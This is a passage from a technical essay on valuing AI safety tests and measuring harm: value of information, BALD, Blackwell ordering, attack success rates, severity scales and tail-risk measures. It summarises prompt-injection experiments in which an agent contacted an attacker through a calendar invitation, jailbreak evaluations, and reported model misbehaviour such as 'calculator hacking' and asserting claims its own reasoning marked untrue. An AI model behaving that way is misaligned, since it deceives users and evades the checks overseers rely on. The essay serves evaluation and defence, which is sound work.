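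- An alarm has a probability of 0.04 × 0.75 + 0.96 × 0.10 = 12.6%. After an alarm, the chance of a flaw is 0.03 / 0.126, or 24%. This is above the 5% threshold, so the developer holds back and gains 0.
- A clear result has a probability of 87.4%, and the chance of a flaw is then 0.01 / 0.874, or 1.1%. The developer releases.
- Over both results, the expected gain is 0.864 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,900 = 67.4.
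- Without the test it was 20, so the test is worth 47.4.

The test prevents an expected loss of 57 from flawed releases but loses 9.6 in gains by wrongly stopping sound systems. The developer should buy it if its price, including the cost of delay, is below 47.4.

An alarm raises the entropy of the developer's beliefs from 0.24 bits to 0.79, so by that measure the developer is less certain than before. DeGroot, discussing surprising results in general, warns against concluding that such evidence carries negative information. The developer can instead value a result by using its new beliefs to calculate how much better the new decision is than the old one. After an alarm, releasing would have an expected loss of 376, and holding back avoids it, so the alarm is worth 376. A clear result is worth nothing, since the developer was going to release anyway. The average over the two results is 0.126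 × 376, which is again 47.4.

Suppose the developer had put the chance of a flaw at 0.5%. An alarm from the same test would raise it to 3.6%, still below 5%. The developer would release either way, so the test is worth nothing, although it yields 0.0085 bits about the flaw on average.

| Chance of a flaw | Best decision without a test | Entropy (bits) | Value of perfect information | Bits expected from the test | Value of the test |
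|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Release | 0.045 | 9.5 | 0.0085 | 0 |
| 4% | Release | 0.24 | 76 | 0.064 | 47.4 |
| 5% | Either | 0.29 | 95 | 0.078 | 61.8 |
| 50% | Hold back | 1 | 50 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 100% | Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy is highest when the chance of a flaw is 50%, but perfect information is worth most at 5%, the threshold at which the developer's decision changes. The test would yield over five times as many bits at 50% as at 4%, yet at 50% it would be worth nothing. Even if it found no flaw, there would still be a 22% chance of one, and the developer would still hold back.

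A test that has zero value by itself can still have value alongside another. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 0.5% and the developer can run a second test of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first one's. Two alarms would raise the chance of a flaw to 22%, enough to stop the release, and the pair of tests is worth 4.3. In an extreme case from Gottwald and Braun, seeing one of two fair coins reveals nothing about whether they match, but seeing both gives the answer. A developer should therefore estimate the value of a whole programme of tests before rejecting individual ones.

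DeGroot proves that, whatever loss the decision-maker uses, the expected value of two successive observations equals the value of the first plus the expected further value of the second. In the example, the first contributes 0 and the second 4.3. This additivity is therefore no reason to prefer entropy, although some statisticians had thought it was special to Shannon's measure.

These figures assume that the decision-maker will use the test result well and that the developer's initial estimate of the chance of a flaw is sound. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as what a signal could save if the decision-maker used it optimally. If managers would release the system on the planned date despite an alarm, the test is worth nothing to them. The test has a positive value if the chance of a flaw is between about 0.7% and 16%. A developer that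 estimates the chance at 0.5% when the evidence supports 4% will reject a test worth 47.4, and the calculation will not reveal the mistake.

### Expected information gain and BALD

Researchers who choose experiments by computer often maximise expected information gain, the number of bits of entropy that an observation should remove. In machine learning the best-known version is the BALD score, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. It measures how much the next observation z should reveal about the unknown parameters θ of a model:

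BALD = H[p(z)] − E_θ[H[p(z | θ)]]

The first term is the entropy of the next observation given everything the developer believes. The second is the average entropy that would remain if the developer knew θ.

Suppose θ is the probability that a system refuses a given request. For one request, the developer thinks θ is either 0 or 1, with equal chances. For another, it already knows that θ is 0.5. The next response has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases. But a single run on the first request would reveal θ, so its BALD score is 1 bit, while a run on the second would give no information about θ, so its score is 0. BALD guides testing better than plain entropy because it ignores randomness that testing cannot remove.

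Expected information gain does not take account of what the bits are about. A test that revealed the system's spelling would yield 1 bit, while the test for the flaw yields 0.064 bits when the chance of a flaw is 4%. A developer that chose tests by expected information gain over both questions would therefore check the spelling first. Counting only bits about the flaw would be better, but the developer would then value the flaw test most when the chance of a flaw is near 50%, where no result would change its decision.

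*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* expresses both quantities with one formula, the expected reduction in the minimum expected loss. If the developer updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, this reduction is the value of sample information, and if the loss is also the log loss, it is the expected information gain. BALD is therefore the value of information to someone whose final task is to state probabilities for θ, scored by the log loss.

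The paper also disputes the common interpretation of BALD as a measure of how much of a model's uncertainty about its predictions would disappear with unlimited data. The team tested this on models simple enough to calculate exactly, after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations. With little data, BALD could be far from the true reduction, because it relies on the model to simulate future data, and a model that has seen little data does this badly. The error shrank as data accumulated.

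Choosing training data by BALD still worked better than choosing it by predictive entropy, even in experiments where BALD was the worse estimate of the long-run reduction. According to the paper, this is probably because such systems choose their data a little at a time, and BALD is better at estimating how much can be learned from the next observation than how much can be learned in the long run. A developer could reasonably use BALD to pick the next prompt to test, but shouldn't report it as a measure of how much uncertainty more testing would remove.

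Value of information has the same weakness, since the developer must predict before running a test how often it will raise an alarm. If the developer's beliefs are wrong, the decision that looks best under them can still be bad. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* calls checks against outside evidence crucial for this reason.

### Tests that are better for every loss

A developer can sometimes compare two tests without choosing a loss. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one experiment more informative than another if, for every decision problem, a statistician can achieve with the first any expected losses achievable with the second.

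QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online economics lecture, sets out three equivalent ways to say that test X is at least as good as test Y:

- Every decision-maker, whatever their losses, expects to do at least as well with X.
- Anyone who has the results of X can imitate Y by adding random noise to them, which statisticians call garbling.
- X lowers expected uncertainty at least as much as Y under every concave measure of uncertainty.

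Shannon entropy and the minimum expected loss of any decision are both concave measures. If X is better than Y in Blackwell's sense, X yields at least as many bits and is worth at least as much in every decision, so the choice of measure doesn't affect the ranking.

The lecture's numerical example can be applied to a release test. Suppose a test can return "pass", "unclear" or "fail". Sound systems get these results 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and flawed systems 10%, 30% and 60%. To avoid unclear results, a manager has staff toss a coin to turn each one into a pass or a fail. Sound systems now pass 75% of the time and flawed systems fail 75% of the time. The new test is a garbled version of the old one, so it cannot be better for anyone. In the release decision with a 4% chance of a flaw, the original test is worth 36 and the new one 33. The expected information also falls, from 0.049 bits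 to 0.030.

The same reasoning shows that, for every loss, a full set of test transcripts is at least as good as any pass mark computed from them, if reading the transcripts takes no effort.

Blackwell's ordering holds on average, so a single result from the better observation can be less informative than one from the worse. DeGroot describes an observation that leaves beliefs unchanged two times out of three and settles the question the rest of the time. A cruder version shifts beliefs slightly every time, but the original is still better for every decision-maker.

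Many pairs of tests have no Blackwell ranking. For example, one test catches 75% of flaws with 10% false alarms, while a stricter one catches 50% but raises a false alarm on 1 sound system in 1,000. At a 4% chance of a flaw, the strict test gives 0.096 bits of information and the first test gives 0.064. But the strict test is worth 37.9 in the release decision and the first is worth 47.4, because missed flaws cause such large losses. If the loss from a flawed release were 300 instead of 1,900, the order would reverse. The developer would then accept up to a 25% chance of a flaw. An alarm from the first test implies a 24% chance, so it would no longer stop the release, and the test would be worth nothing. The strict test would still be worth 5.9. For pairs like this, the developer has to know its losses before it can say which test is better.

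Comparing bits under many different starting beliefs does not solve the problem, because yielding more bits under all of them is a weaker condition than being more valuable for every loss function. *Coarse-Graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh et al., 2017) studies cases where one information source yields at least as many bits as another whatever the starting beliefs, yet is worse for some decision.

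### Value of information in AI testing

Few people have applied these calculations to tests of AI systems. The fullest example is Srivastava's *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (November 2026), a framework for companies deciding which AI projects to try out. It uses the value of perfect information as an upper limit on what any pilot could be worth, and the value of sample information to estimate what the specific pilot on offer is worth. Its companies, costs and results are all invented to demonstrate the method.

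The main examples concern customer refunds. One proposed system only recommends refunds to a human. Its pilot would cost $80,000 and provide information worth $151,051, so under the framework the pilot is worth funding. A second system would issue refunds itself, up to a limit. A live pilot would cost $200,000, but even perfect information about the system's commercial value is worth only $88,629, so the pilot is not worth funding, whatever its design.

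A third system issues refunds after a human approves each one. The recommendation is to redesign the project first, because the framework's separate risk rules would forbid the planned expansion whatever a pilot found. The $140,000 pilot appears to be the best investment, since its information is worth $335,104 on paper. But as in the release example, a pilot is not worth its price if the result cannot change the decision.

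Srivastava also calculates the value of testing a safety control, such as a reviewer meant to stop improper refunds. The test is to plant 59 improper requests and count how many the control catches. Catching all 59 would show with 95% confidence that the control stops at least 95% of such requests. The developer's initial belief about that rate is centred on 70%, and expansion would bring in $1.5 million. Perfect information about the control is worth $1,139,964, but the 59 attempts are worth $364,648, about a third as much. A developer that based its testing budget on the value of perfect information could spend far more than the test is worth.

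Srivastava's framework does not address the question that matters most for safety, which is how much it is worth to learn about risk. For the system that issues refunds by itself, Srivastava recommends a $15,000 "shadow" run, in which the system makes decisions that nobody carries out. The run can reveal how often the system errs but not what it earns, so its value for the commercial decision is zero. Srivastava justifies the run by what the company would learn about risk, without putting a value on that knowledge.

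Work on dangerous capabilities leaves a similar gap. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, present their model as a way to think about the value of information from testing. They rank tests by the severity of the danger each can detect and calculate how likely a set of tests is to detect that a system has crossed a threshold. They deliberately leave out the harms such a system could cause. The model gives detection rates, but without those harms and a set of options to choose between, it cannot be used to judge whether a better detection rate would be worth the resources it would require.

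Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of evidence instead. Kaur calculates the largest factor by which a single result from red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its faults, can change belief on a fixed testing budget. Kaur also checks eight sets of tests against the standard of evidence a safety claim would need. Current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but fall several orders of magnitude short for rare, catastrophic ones.

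A developer could connect Kaur's factor to a decision by also calculating the factor needed to change that decision. In the release example, an alarm multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.75 / 0.10, or 7.5. If the developer starts from a 0.5% chance of a flaw, reaching the 5% threshold requires a factor of at least 10.5, so the test is worth nothing there. When the largest factor a test can produce is smaller than the required factor, the developer can drop the test or enlarge it without estimating anything else.

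*Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) observes that companies often have plenty of measurements of their models and know a good deal about how people use them, but typically lack a structured way to turn this into evidence for a decision. This is partly why calculations like the one in the release example are rare. The arithmetic fits on one page, but a developer usually lacks a written list of its options, a rough loss for each, and a statement made before the test of which results would change its decision.

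## Expected harm: how often and how bad

Expected harm is expected loss with only the harms counted. If harmless outcomes have a severity of zero, it equals the probability of a harmful outcome times the average severity of harmful outcomes:

expected harm = P(harm) × E[severity | harm]

System B deletes records in 1 of every 1,000 runs, which costs $1,000,000 each time, so its expected harm is $1,000 per run. A system that made a $10,000 mistake in 1 of every 10 runs would have the same expected harm. If a system can do several kinds of harm, the developer multiplies frequency by severity for each kind and adds up the results.

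Expected harm does not count benefits, so a chatbot that never replied would get the best possible score of zero. The measure is most useful for comparing systems or safeguards with similar benefits, not for deciding whether to release a system at all.

Developers often estimate frequency and severity by different methods, but multiplying the two estimates is valid only if both describe the same kind of use. Suppose customers get a harmful reply in 1 conversation in 1,000, with an average severity of $100, while professional testers provoke replies with an average severity of $50,000. The expected harm to customers is 10 cents per conversation. Multiplying the customers' rate by the testers' severity would give $50, which is 500 times too high. Errors in the two estimates also multiply, so underestimating the rate by a factor of three and the severity by a factor of five underestimates the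 expected harm by a factor of 15.

### Predicting how often

OpenAI's deployment simulation can estimate how often a model will behave badly before it is released. The new model answers users' messages from real conversations with an earlier model. Williams and colleagues used this method to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine involved conduct such as lying about tools. The conversations came from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Another AI model graded each reply, so the accuracy of the rates depends on the accuracy of its grading.

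OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour actually occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 6.7 or 15 times in 100,000.

The simulation was also good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that have caused trouble before. Across three new releases and nine kinds of prohibited content, 13 of the 27 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of these and the existing tests for 7. Across all 27 rates, the simulation was right for 20 and the existing tests for 16.

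For GPT-5.4, the simulation also predicted the size of the rates better than the existing tests did in six of nine categories. The team doesn't treat this result as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The simulation was more accurate than assuming unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average.

That average is a poor measure of harm because the team scored the forecasts by log loss, which gives an error of a given factor more weight when the behaviour is common than when it is rare, even if the common behaviour is mild. The simulation would have had the better average score without one common behaviour, presenting as fact claims that the model had marked as untrue in its own reasoning. The simulation predicted 127 cases of this per 100,000 replies, while the previous model's rate was 268 and the actual rate was 322.

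Models also rarely recognise replayed conversations as tests. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of those from ordinary tests. A developer without its own logs can replay public conversations instead, though the results are less accurate. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

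Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an unreleased agent act on real systems could also cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. The team therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model was shown pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code and records of past tool use.

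OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. In a service that sends a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day. OpenAI still relies on red-teaming and targeted tests for harms that are rare but severe.

Accident reports alone cannot fill this gap. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that such reports rarely record exposure, meaning how much people used the system, in hours, tasks or tool calls. To estimate how often coding agents cause losses like the deleted PocketOS database and the professor's lost syllabus, we would also need the number of sessions in which similar agents deleted nothing.

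### Rates without severities

Deployment simulation predicts how often harmful replies occur, but not how severe they are. A reply containing one insult and a reply calling for violence each count as one hateful reply. This limitation matters whenever one rate rises while another falls, as happened between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The last row of the table treats each reply that helps with violent wrongdoing as five times as severe as a hateful one, a factor chosen only for illustration.

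| Per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful replies | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Replies that help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Total, equal severity | 42.7 | 41.0 | 54.9 |
| Total, violent wrongdoing five times as severe | 142.3 | 104.6 | 118.5 |

Harm in these two categories rose by 29% if they are treated as equally severe, but fell by 17% if help with violence is treated as five times as severe as hate. The ranking of the two models reverses at a ratio of about 2.4, because hateful replies rose by 21.2 per 100,000 while replies that help with violence fell by 9.0.

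The simulation correctly predicted that hate would rise and help with violence would fall. But with equal severities, it predicted a slight fall in total expected harm, which actually rose by a large amount. A developer therefore needs to know roughly how much each rate will change, as well as in which direction, to tell whether expected harm will rise.

### Attack success rates

Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. What counts as a success depends on the evaluator, so the rate may not measure how often harm occurs. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models, of which 66 reported an attack success rate. Five papers developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition or left the judgment to the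 evaluator, which might be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model.

Wan and colleagues then ran eight of these evaluators on the same responses from two older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. Under one attack, measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A researcher who labelled the responses by hand found rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3, which is no clear difference. One evaluator made Llama-3 look safer (1.9% against 4.4% for Llama-2), mainly because it missed fake news and fake reviews. Another made Llama-3 look more dangerous (7.7% against 3.5%), mainly because it counted refusals that mentioned bombs as harmful. Large differences were more robust, and a second attack was far more effective than the first according to all eight evaluators.

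In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer, because the rates measure different things or measure them badly. For example, studies may allow different numbers of tries. If an attack works 1% of the time, a study that allows one try will report a success rate of about 1%, while a study that counts any success in 100 independent tries will report about 63%.

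An attack can also look successful when the response is of no use to the attacker. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports 225 automated attacks on each of two models that have since been replaced, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model's responses were judged by the other. Claude rated 60.9% of the attacks on GPT-4o as successful, and GPT-4o rated 40.0% of those on Claude as successful. One of the researchers then read every response rated successful and counted only those with concrete steps for causing harm. The rates fell to 45.8% for GPT-4o and zero for Claude, whose neatly structured refusals GPT-4o had often misclassified as compliance.

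The judges' figures make GPT-4o look about one and a half times as easy to attack as Claude, but they are not directly comparable because a different judge produced each one. In the verified figures, 103 attacks on GPT-4o produced usable instructions and none on Claude did. These figures depend on a single reader, who kept no record of individual decisions. The team also had automated graders apply a published scoring guide. The two that scored every response rated 43% to 44% of GPT-4o's responses as harmful and 5% to 12% of Claude's. Claude's true rate may not be zero, but the gap between the models is still large.

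*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in existing benchmarks. A substantial share of the responses they count as successful attacks fail a check of whether the instructions would work.

Even working instructions do no harm until someone follows them. Riegler and colleagues mention a metric by Chen and colleagues that accounts for this by weighting an attack's severity by the likelihood that anyone would carry out the threat. The metric estimates that likelihood from the cost of carrying it out. An attack success rate is therefore at best one factor in how often harm occurs, and it does not measure how severe the harm is.

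### Grading what an agent did

When an agent acts, a developer can grade the severity of the action itself. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, proposes a seven-level scale based on the worst thing an agent did on an attacker's behalf:

| Level | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing harmful |
| 1 | Tried something harmful, but a safeguard blocked it |
| 2 | Did something reversible that affected only its user |
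| 3 | Did something irreversible that affected only its user |
| 4 | Affected another person, an outside address or shared data |
| 5 | Gave someone new access or powers |
| 6 | Took a series of harmful actions of increasing severity |

The level depends partly on the agent's environment. For example, adding text to a file is reversible only if the drive keeps old versions.

Owiredu-Ashley applied the scale to tests in a simulated office, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model; three newer models did nothing harmful in any of their tests. One defence, a tool filter, removed the agent's dangerous tools, including email, and the attack success rate fell from 40% to 0%. But in one of the 55 episodes with the filter, the agent still contacted the attacker by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar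 event titled "Important message!" The benchmark checked only for an email, so it recorded no attack, although the episode was a level 4 on the severity scale.

The filter was still a great improvement. Without it, 24 episodes reached level 4 and three reached level 3. With it, the calendar invitation was the only harmful episode. At every level, the filter did not increase the number of episodes at or above that level, so total severity falls whatever severity scores we assign, as long as higher levels get higher scores.

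The results for another defence, called spotlighting, are less clear. It marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. In 50 episodes with each setup, it cut the attack success rate from 48% to 40%. Level 4 episodes fell from 30 to 24, but level 5 rose from none to one and level 6 from one to two. Level 3 stayed at four. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse each level is than the one below:

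| How severity rises | Total without defence | Total with spotlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Severity equals the level number | 138 | 125 |
| Doubles at each level, from 1 at level 3 | 72 | 72 |
| Triples at each level, from 1 at level 3 | 121 | 139 |

Spotlighting reduces harm if severity rises by less than a factor of two per level and increases it if severity rises faster. Published scales differ on how steeply severity should rise. Rabanser and colleagues give low, medium and high violations weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so severity doubles at each step. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) in which each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Neither scale was designed for Owiredu-Ashley's levels, but if their steps were applied to those levels, spotlighting would leave harm unchanged under the first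 scale and increase it under the second.

The evidence against spotlighting is also thin. It consists of four episodes at level 5 or 6, three with the defence and one without. If spotlighting did not affect how often such episodes occur, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 62% of the time.

The choice of grader also affects the result. Owiredu-Ashley graded episodes with a fixed-rule program and compared its grades with those of three AI judges. Each judge agreed with the program on at least 86% of episodes, but all three rated every level 6 episode as level 4 because they missed the escalation from one action to the next. If the judges had graded the spotlighting tests and made only this mistake, the tripled totals would have been 97 without the defence and 91 with it, so spotlighting would have looked like an improvement.

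### Severity in a reliability score

Rabanser and colleagues combine frequency and severity in a wider assessment of agents, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They measure four dimensions:

- consistency: whether an agent gets the same results, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task
- robustness: whether it still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or users rephrase their requests
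- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds
- safety: how often it breaks the rules for a task, and how severe the violations are

The safety score is 1 minus expected harm, where expected harm is the share of tasks with a violation times the average weight of those violations. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because averaging would hide rare disasters. If an agent causes catastrophic harm, with a weight of 1, in 1% of tasks, its safety score is still 0.99. In an average of all four dimensions, a 0.01 increase in its consistency score could offset that harm. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint instead.

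Keeping safety separate solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99. The weights are capped, so the worst possible violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one. A developer can avoid some of these problems by looking at rate and severity separately.

The tests covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, though the newest models broke fewer rules. In simulated customer service, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Severe violations were rare, so the tests give little information about how often they happen.

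### Whether anyone can specify harm

All these calculations require a list of harms and some idea of how bad each one is. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that a complete specification of harm is impossible. Let O be the true classification of outcomes as harmful or harmless, and let I be whatever a system's rules or training encode about it. The claim is that

I(O; I) < H(O)

H(O) is the entropy of the true classification O, and the mutual information I(O; I) is the number of bits that the specification I provides about O. Young's proof starts from the premise that harm is defined outside the system, so O must contain information that is missing from I. A perfect specification would contradict this, because it would determine O completely.

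The first step assumes what the proof is meant to show. Suppose a contract defines harm as any loss of a customer's records. The definition comes from outside the system, but a one-line rule can reproduce it exactly, which makes the two sides of the inequality equal. Whether a specification is missing something depends on the particular harm, and knowing where the harm's definition comes from isn't enough to tell.

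Young's examples are more persuasive than the proof. In one, a hospital system told to "minimise harm" must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. Even if it could predict every medical outcome, people would disagree about which choice does less harm. Young calls this ambiguity semantic entropy, which is unrelated to the measure of the same name for disagreement among a model's answers. Pan and colleagues list a similar practical difficulty, the lack of an agreed definition of failure, among the main problems in making AI reliable. They call for standard categories with severity classes.

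But a developer can often rank two systems without specifying harm completely. Ordering the outcomes by severity was enough to show that the tool filter helped. In other cases, a range of estimates may be enough. Suppose System C never deletes anything, but in 1 run in 200 it shows one customer's records to another. System B's expected harm is $1,000 per run, so C's is lower if a leak costs less than $200,000. If reviewers' estimates run from $20,000 to $150,000, C's expected harm is between $100 and $750 per run, and they can all prefer C without agreeing on a figure. If one of them puts the cost at $500,000, C's expected harm becomes $2,500 and the ranking reverses. The developer then has to decide whether a leak costs more or less than $200,000, which is easier than finding the exact cost.

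The range must also allow for errors in frequency. If the estimated rate of leaks could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the ranking could reverse anywhere from about $133,000 to $300,000. The reviewer who said $150,000 might then prefer B.

Ranges do not help with harms that nobody has thought of. Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, first appeared in GPT-5.1. A developer listing possible harms before that release would probably have left it out. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search through simulated replies would have caught it before release, but calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only new behaviour in the releases they studied.

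A range also cannot settle a dispute about how to combine harms. In Young's hospital, better estimates could change the mind of someone who wants the lowest total harm, because their choice depends on whether the severe injury is more than five times as bad as a moderate one. Someone who wants to spare the worst-off patient would treat the severe injury first whatever the ratio. Expected harm is a probability-weighted total, so a developer that ranks systems by it has already rejected the second view.

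## Tail and worst-case measures

System D, from the earlier example, makes a $10,000 mistake in 1 of every 10 runs and has the same expected loss as System B. A small company could probably budget for D's mistakes, but a single deletion by B might bankrupt it. Tail measures can distinguish the two systems by describing the most harmful fraction of cases, and worst-case measures can do so by describing the most harmful case in a stated set.

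### Value at risk and CVaR

Value at risk (VaR) comes from banking. At the 99% level, it is the smallest amount that covers the loss in at least 99% of cases:

VaR₉₉ = the smallest ℓ for which P(loss ≤ ℓ) ≥ 0.99

System B loses nothing in 99.9% of runs, so its VaR at 99% is $0, and would still be $0 if each deletion cost $1 billion. VaR at 99% is the smallest loss among the worst 1% of cases, however large the other losses are. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) criticise VaR for this in *Expected Shortfall*.

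They propose the average loss in the worst 1% instead. They call it expected shortfall, but work on AI mostly uses the name conditional value at risk, or CVaR. The worst 1% of B's runs consists of the 0.1% that end in a deletion and another 0.9% that lose nothing, so

CVaR₉₉ = (0.001 × $1,000,000 + 0.009 × $0) / 0.01 = $100,000

The calculation has to include only some of the harmless runs. A common shortcut averages every loss at or above the VaR, but B's VaR is $0, so this would include all of its runs and give $1,000, one hundredth of the correct figure. Acerbi and Tasche show that the shortcut is safe only when losses vary continuously. For losses that jump between values, *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) gives a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev that takes a weighted average of the VaR and the mean loss beyond it. For B the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the result is again $100,000.

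| | System B | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per run | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| VaR at 99% | $0 | $10,000 |
| CVaR at 99% | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Largest possible loss in one run | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

VaR makes D look like the riskier system, while CVaR makes B look ten times as risky as D.

VaR can also jump suddenly as losses add up. For System B, the 99% VaR of the total loss is $0 over 10 runs but $1,000,000 over 11, because the chance of at least one deletion has just passed 1%. Acerbi and Tasche argue that a risk measure should never give a combination more risk than the sum of its parts, a condition that CVaR meets and VaR does not.

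CVaR adds less than it seems to when failures are very rare. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that if failures are rarer than the chosen tail, CVaR is proportional to the average loss. For B, CVaR at 99% is the expected loss divided by 0.01. A system that lost $2,000,000 in 1 of every 2,000 runs would have the same expected loss as B, and therefore the same CVaR at 99%. At 99.95%, the CVaR would be $1,000,000 for B and $2,000,000 for the other system, but a developer would need many thousands of runs to estimate it directly, because it depends on the worst 1 in 2,000.

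### Failures over many runs

A developer may care less about the average loss than about whether a disaster will happen at all. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For System B, this is 63% over 1,000 runs and 99.3% over 5,000.

The formula assumes that the developer knows p. Suppose instead that the developer thinks B's deletion rate is equally likely to be 0 or 0.002. The average rate is still 0.001, so the expected loss is still $1,000 per run. But there is now a 50% chance that B never deletes anything, and the chance of at least one deletion in 1,000 runs falls to 43%.

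| | Rate known to be 0.001 | Rate equally likely to be 0 or 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per run | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Chance of a deletion in 1,000 runs | 63% | 43% |
| CVaR at 99% of the total loss over 1,000 runs | $4.4 million | $6.1 million |
| Chance of a deletion in the next 1,000 runs, after 1,000 without one | 63% | 10% |

The developer's ignorance lowers this chance without making B safer. The developer should still expect one deletion per 1,000 runs on average, but deletions are now more likely to come several at a time, which raises the CVaR of the total.

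The last row of the table shows the effect of 1,000 clean runs. They make a rate of zero much more plausible if the developer thought it was possible, but they change nothing if the developer already knows the rate.

### Rare answers to a single query

The chance of failure varies from query to query. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a single response to it shows a given behaviour.

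Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a test with one response per query can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. For each request, they took the single "greedy" answer that a model gives at temperature zero, then drew 10,000 random answers. Another AI model judged which answers were harmful.

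| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers sampled per request can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more requests in samples of over 1,000.

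The right-hand column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly labelled 1 harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on about 63% of requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges are fallible. The column also counts a request that produces harm once in 10,000 answers the same as one that produces it every time, so each request's probability of harm would be more useful.

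Estimating such small probabilities by plain sampling is expensive, so the team used importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. The evaluator draws k answers from a comparison model q, which gives harmful answers more often than the target model p. The evaluator then corrects for this by weighting each harmful answer by how much less likely it is under the target:

estimate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

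Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose a comparison version of System B, running on dummy data, deletes records in half its runs. Each deletion gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002. If 500 of 1,000 runs end in a deletion, the estimate is 500 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.001, with a standard error of about 3% of that figure. It would take about a million runs of B itself to reach the same precision.

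For the language models, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to match its estimates. It requires a comparison model that can produce every harmful answer the target can, because the estimate leaves out any kind of harm the comparison model never produces. The team's method also requires access to the target model's internal parameters, which outside evaluators often lack.

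An estimate that is accurate for one wording of a request may be far off for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about 1 in a million to 19% under the most harmful rewording.

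### Forecasting the worst queries

No developer can test every wording that users will try. To extrapolate from tested queries to untested ones, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Their method has three steps:

- Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
- Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of its rarity, meaning the share of test queries that score at least as high.
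- Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to the rarity of the worst query in deployment.
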